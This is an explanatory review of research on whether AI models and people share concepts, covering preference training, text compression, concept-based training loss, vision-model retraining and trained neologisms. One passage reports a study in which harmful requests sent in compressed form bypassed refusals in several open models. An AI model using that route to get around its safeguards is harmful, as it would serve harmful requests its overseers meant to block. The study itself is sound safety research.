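Preference training may make a model better at answering the average person but worse at understanding others. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this with ten open models in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. Most came in pairs built on the same base model, one with preference training and one without. The researchers simulated many people with each model by adding descriptions such as age, job and home town to the prompt, or by making its answers more random.

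The first task was to choose a colour for each of 199 words. People's answers differ more from one another's than from their own earlier answers, which suggests that people have different associations and aren't answering at random. Murthy and colleagues' measure of this difference was 15.82 for people and lower for every model. Preference training lowered it further by about 0.5 on average, which is small on that scale.

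In the second task, the simulated people answered similarity questions about animals and politicians, like those in Marti and colleagues' study. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group held more than one version of a concept, which for real people was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. The probabilities were well below these for most of the models, and preference training lowered them by about 8 percentage points on average. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed consistent points of view.

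These results don't apply equally to all preference training. The one pair of models that would have tested training on human preferences couldn't be compared, because the model without preference training gave too many invalid answers. The remaining comparisons all involve training on AI-generated preferences. One pair, based on Gemma, sometimes showed the opposite effect. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the tests used only English.

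A loss of diversity could leave some users misunderstood. Suppose 70% of people who ask for "a light lunch" want a small one, and 30% want one that is low in fat. A model that always uses the first meaning will be right for 70% of users, while one that picks each meaning as often as users intend it will be right only 58% of the time. Training for average approval would therefore favour the first model, even though it would always misinterpret the minority's request on its first attempt and the second would get it right 30% of the time.

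People in the minority may not realise what has gone wrong, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their concepts. Describing themselves to the model might not help much. Their age, job and home town may reveal little about what they mean by "light", and such descriptions didn't produce human levels of diversity in the experiment.

Murthy and colleagues showed a loss of variety in simulated answers. They didn't test whether models misunderstand real users with unusual concepts, so this harm is a prediction. A model with less varied answers may still understand less common meanings and use them when the conversation makes them clear.

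### Shorter text that seems to mean the same

A summary can preserve the facts in a message but lose what the reader needs to act well. Suppose a carer writes, "Mrs Lee would rather we didn't ring her daughter unless it's an emergency", and a program shortens this to "Emergency contact: daughter". A night nurse who read either version would know whom to ring in an emergency, but one who read only the summary might also ring the daughter about a missed meal.

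Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found a more serious loss of this kind. Some systems save computing power by converting long texts into a smaller set of internal representations before a language model processes them. Developers train these systems to preserve a text's content well enough to reconstruct it. When harmful requests reached the models in this compressed form, the models refused fewer of them:

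| Model | Refused as ordinary text | Refused when compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 63% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 9% |

If the original request can be reconstructed from its compressed form, the information that makes it harmful is still there. In the two models they examined internally, Nguyen and Lin found that compression weakened the activity normally associated with refusing, and the harmful information often failed to trigger a refusal. Restoring that activity brought refusals back to near their original rates, which shows that the models could still refuse. The information bottleneck suggests why this can happen. The compression was trained for reconstruction, and nothing in that training rewarded preserving refusals.

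The experiment used small, mostly old models and compressed the whole request as a stress test. Systems normally compress only long documents and leave the user's request as ordinary text. The failure occurs under the test's conditions, but it has not yet been shown to affect current products.

Compression can also produce text that models understand but people struggle to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, prompted models to shorten texts without keeping them readable for people. The results, which they call BabelTele, combine abbreviations, symbols, emoji and words from several languages. By the researchers' measure, BabelTele preserved 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. In a small test with ten long texts, university students answered questions less accurately from BabelTele than from the originals,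 while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

The 99.5% figure doesn't hold for every combination of models. This table shows how much of their original accuracy three models kept when they answered 214 questions from texts that different models had shortened:

| Reader | Shortened by GPT-5.4 | By Claude | By Gemini | By Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 96% | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini | 96% | 96% | 91% | 79% |
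| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 96% | 88% | 75% |

The results depend much more on which model shortened the text than on which model read it. If the main problem were that two models used the same symbols differently, we would expect larger differences between readers. Kimi more likely left out details or expressed them unclearly for everyone. The students' difficulty doesn't show a difference in concepts either, since someone can understand an idea and still be unable to read it in an unfamiliar code.

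The difficulty could still cause misunderstandings when AI agents send each other messages that people need to check. A supervisor could ask another model to translate, but the translation might omit the same things as the shortened text. In Mrs Lee's case, a fluent translation of "Emergency contact: daughter" would not show that she had asked the staff not to ring. Zhu and colleagues measured how well models could answer questions and complete tasks using BabelTele. They didn't test whether human supervisors would miss something important, so that risk is also a prediction.

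## Can people and AI systems be brought to share concepts?

Researchers have tried to bring models' concepts closer to people's by changing what a model learns to predict, rearranging its internal representations, and adding new words to the language that people and models share. The first two methods change only the model. New words could be used either to teach a model a human concept or to give people a name for one of the model's concepts.

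### Predicting any word with the right meaning

Ordinary training treats the word in the text as the only right answer. If a text reads "this sticker can be placed here", a model gets no more credit for expecting "attached" than for expecting "banana". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, instead reward a model for predicting any word in a set of contextual synonyms, meaning words that could replace the original in that sentence:

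concept loss = −log (p(placed) + p(attached) + p(put) + …)

The table gives made-up probabilities for three models, with the losses in bits.

| Model | placed | attached | put | Ordinary loss | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 1.74 |

The ordinary loss depends only on "placed", so A and C tie. The concept loss depends only on the total for the three words, so A and B tie, even though B prefers "attached". Training combines the two:

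total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × concept loss

With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1.74 for A, 2.24 for B and 2.03 for C. In information bottleneck terms, raising λ moves the target from the exact word towards its meaning.

The method needs no human labels. For each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, it takes the model's 100 most likely next words. It then either keeps up to ten whose embeddings are close to the original word's, or prompts a version of the model trained to follow instructions to pick the synonyms. All other tokens keep the ordinary loss.

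Zhang and colleagues trained nine base models this way: Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and Falcon 3 models with 1, 3 and 7 billion. Each run used 8,000 short passages and took between half an hour and two hours on one graphics processor. The method needs little computing power, but nobody has reported trying it on a large current model.

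The researchers then compared the models' embeddings of sentences with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. Concept-trained models matched the ratings better than both the base models and models given ordinary training on the same passages, and the match improved as λ rose. As a control, the researchers trained models with random words in place of each set of synonyms. These models did best at the lowest λ tested, 0.25, and got worse as it rose, so the gains depend on what the words mean and don't come merely from a looser target.

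Concept training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and other facts, but not on questions that test common sense about everyday situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common sense depends on expectations that synonyms don't capture. For example, a model can learn that "jar" and "pot" are sometimes interchangeable without learning which one will crack if someone pours boiling water into it.

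These results mainly concern inner structure, because they show which sentences a model represents as similar. The study didn't test typicality or the boundaries of categories such as "bird". The embeddings also came only from the last layer, where a model prepares its next prediction. Concept training may therefore have made existing knowledge of meaning easier to read there without adding to it.

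Two further findings fit this explanation. Applying the concept loss to one word per passage worked about as well as applying it to all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers also gave the models a standard kind of further training that pulls together the embeddings of sentences when one implies the other. Before this training, the differently trained versions of a model differed by up to 30 points on the embedding tests. Afterwards, all the versions, including those trained on random synonyms, were within 2 points of each other.

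### Does merging synonyms erase distinctions?

The concept loss removes the penalty for failing to predict whether a writer chose "placed" or "attached", but it doesn't reward a model for treating the two words as identical. For model A, the ordinary loss of 2.32 bits is 1.15 bits for the set plus 1.17 bits for picking "placed" within it. When λ is 1, training ignores the second part, so the model gains nothing at that position from clues that help only with picking the word within the set.

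Training a model to treat synonyms alike matters more for some words than for others. Suppose a medical note reads "the patient consented to the examination", and the model's set of synonyms for "consented" includes "agreed" and "submitted". Training would then do less to teach the model to detect signs that a patient had no real choice. The model is especially likely to produce such a set if it already represents the three words as nearly the same, so the method could reinforce a mismatch that people would want to correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could overextend concepts and amplify stereotypes, and people only spot-checked the sets.

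There is also evidence that concept training doesn't make models less precise in general. The concept-trained models predicted the exact nouns, verbs and adjectives in new texts better than both the base models and the models with ordinary training. They were slightly worse than the models with ordinary training at predicting all tokens together. The sets of equivalent words also depend on context, so a model can treat "put" and "attached" as equivalent for stickers but not for kettles.

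But an average over many words can hide the loss of a few important distinctions. A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only by a near-synonym, such as "The patient consented" and "The patient submitted", and check whether a model still draws different conclusions about the patient after concept training.

### Retraining on human similarity judgments

Vision models are biased towards appearance even in simple odd-one-out choices. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that most people shown pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of its background and texture. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this bias by retraining vision models on similarity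 judgments like those people make.

They started from people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects. These choices cover only 1,854 pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models trained directly on so few pictures fit them too closely and forget much of what they knew. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and kept its weights fixed. They learned a simple transformation of its representations that made them predict people's choices, including how divided people would be. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 62%, compared with an estimated limit of 67%.
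2. They used this "teacher" to judge 10 million triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. Each triplet had two pictures from one cluster of similar pictures and one from another. For the fox, starfish and cat, the teacher might give an 80% chance that the fox and the cat belong together.
3. They retrained other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher, while discouraging large changes to their weights.

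The students therefore learned from a model's imitation of people. To test how well this worked, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using triplets at three levels of abstraction. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people did.

| Triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
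| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Models can score higher than people here because the standard is the majority's answer, which individuals often don't share. Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more human-like. On the broadest triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

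Retraining mainly changed inner structure, especially the relations between broad categories. One model had represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, but after retraining it placed them nearer to other animals. Many of the models already matched people on category boundaries, so retraining had less room to improve those.

The new structure also helped with other tasks. When models had to learn each category from one labelled picture, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to misclassify. Because these tests used probes, they show that the representations became more useful. They don't show that a complete system would use its concepts as people do.

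Retraining takes little computing power, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*. Collecting millions of human choices took more effort, but other researchers had already done it. Most of the student models were small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the new triplets but didn't retrain them. They did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, and clearly worse than the retrained ones. The researchers suggest a similar method could help language models, but they didn't try it.

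The method also gives each pair of pictures a single similarity score, although people's judgments change with context. Because people hold different versions of the same concept, training on their combined choices may bring a model closer to the majority and further from some individuals. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that copying human judgments perfectly may be undesirable because they contain mistakes and contradictions.

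### The case for new words

Retraining pushes a model towards concepts that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people also need new words (neologisms) for machines' concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word for a machine's concept can hide the difference. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have been a reminder that the neuron might not respond to everything that people call sentiment.

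A new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think descriptions of every computation in a network are too detailed and tests of its behaviour alone are too coarse.

One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. The reply is that systems that outperform people are likely to have more concepts that people lack. The example offered is a surprising move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

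Another objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. If English had no word "house", we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes, because people can understand a concept that is hard to discuss. Grandmasters, for example, seem to have learned from AlphaZero's concepts without names for them. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that a name alone doesn't explain a concept.

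### Training a new word into a model

To teach a model a new word, researchers add one entry to its input table and put the word into requests such as "Give me a ~short answer." They adjust only that entry's numbers until the requests produce the intended kind of answer. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within 10 guesses. A new word for "diverse" made the model's guesses much more varied.

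Researchers also trained a new word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly or poorly. This word is closer to a machine concept, because the answers Gemma rates highly may differ from those a person would. With the new word in place of "good", requests for "extremely good" answers produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, the model refused to give one. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

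Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more widely on Gemma 3 4B. They measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the examples − usual score)

Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap. A word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

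New words are more practical than retraining in that they require adjusting far fewer numbers and people can choose when to use them. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words into Mistral 7B by adjusting 4,096 numbers for each, compared with about 3.4 million for a common method of fine-tuning. But a new word adds little when people can already describe what they want. The word "~short" cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, while an ordinary English instruction cut it to 55. For "~kidmode", meaning suitable for children, the English instruction worked better than the new word.

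The advantage was clearer for a concept that is hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to mean answers that would have a higher probability under Gemini, a stronger model. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead.

Results on combining newly trained words are mixed. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for short answers, answers with many numbers and answers to which Gemini assigns high probability, then asked for all three at once. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the new words scored 0.48, while examples in the prompt scored 0.39. In Mistral, adding "~short" to a request for a "~kidmode" answer reduced the share of the gap closed for "~kidmode" from 69% to 23%. But "~kidmode" combined sensibly with some ordinary language. "Not ~kidmode" made an answer more technical,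 and "anti-~kidmode" made it more technical still.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained new words into open Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. None of the studies used a larger model, and none trained a word into a leading closed model. Doing so would require access to the model's embeddings.

Because the model's other weights don't change, a new word can only activate abilities the model already has. If a model has never learned to distinguish consenting from not objecting, a new word for consent won't create the distinction. Inferring a person's concepts and values together has a similar limit.

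### Does the word mean the same to both sides?

If the model gives the intended answers, the new word works, at least in the kind of request used to train it. To learn more, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what the word means, then put its description into the request in place of the word. An accurate description should have the same effect. They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions that a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a set of questions. The table shows how much of the gap each closed. A figure above 100% means a stronger effect than in the training examples.

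| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The test exposed a poor description that would otherwise have been easy to miss, for the word meaning frequent use of "like". It also revealed odd synonyms, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for the word meaning single-sentence answers. Requests for "a lack answer" then reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence. They also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but they relied on their own sense of English to judge that people wouldn't share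 it. Some people might well give a short reply if asked for "a lack answer".

The substitution test is also limited because it compares effects on only one measure, such as the number of sentences. Two words could shorten answers equally while one also made them ruder.

Africa and Holmes used a wider range of questions to train and test new words:

- **Naming:** what is the distinctive behaviour in this answer?
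- **Recognition:** does this answer show the behaviour that the word names?
- **Comparison:** which of two answers shows more of it?
- **Counterfactual:** which change would make an answer stop showing it?

Pilot tests on two smaller Qwen models measured how well each word let a model recognise new examples, and whether its comparisons stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases, while words trained on the four kinds of question almost always passed. A model can therefore produce the right behaviour when it sees a word without having learned the boundaries of the concept well enough to recognise that behaviour in someone else's answer.

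These tests all examine the model, not people. Researchers already know what they mean by a word that stands for flattery or brevity, but people have to learn a machine concept before they can share it. To learn Gemma's concept of a good answer, people could study answers it had rated and then try to predict its ratings of new ones. None of these studies tested whether people could do this.

Such a test would need many borderline cases. Suppose a person and a model both decide whether a word applies to 100 answers, of which 90 are easy. If they agree on all the easy answers and half of the difficult ones, they agree 95% of the time, even though they would agree on as many difficult answers if one of them tossed a coin. The counterfactual question would also help, because people can predict a model's ratings for the wrong reason. Someone who noticed only that Gemma gives high ratings to effusive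 answers might predict most of its ratings correctly, but wrongly expect an answer to lose its high rating when an editor cuts the effusive parts.
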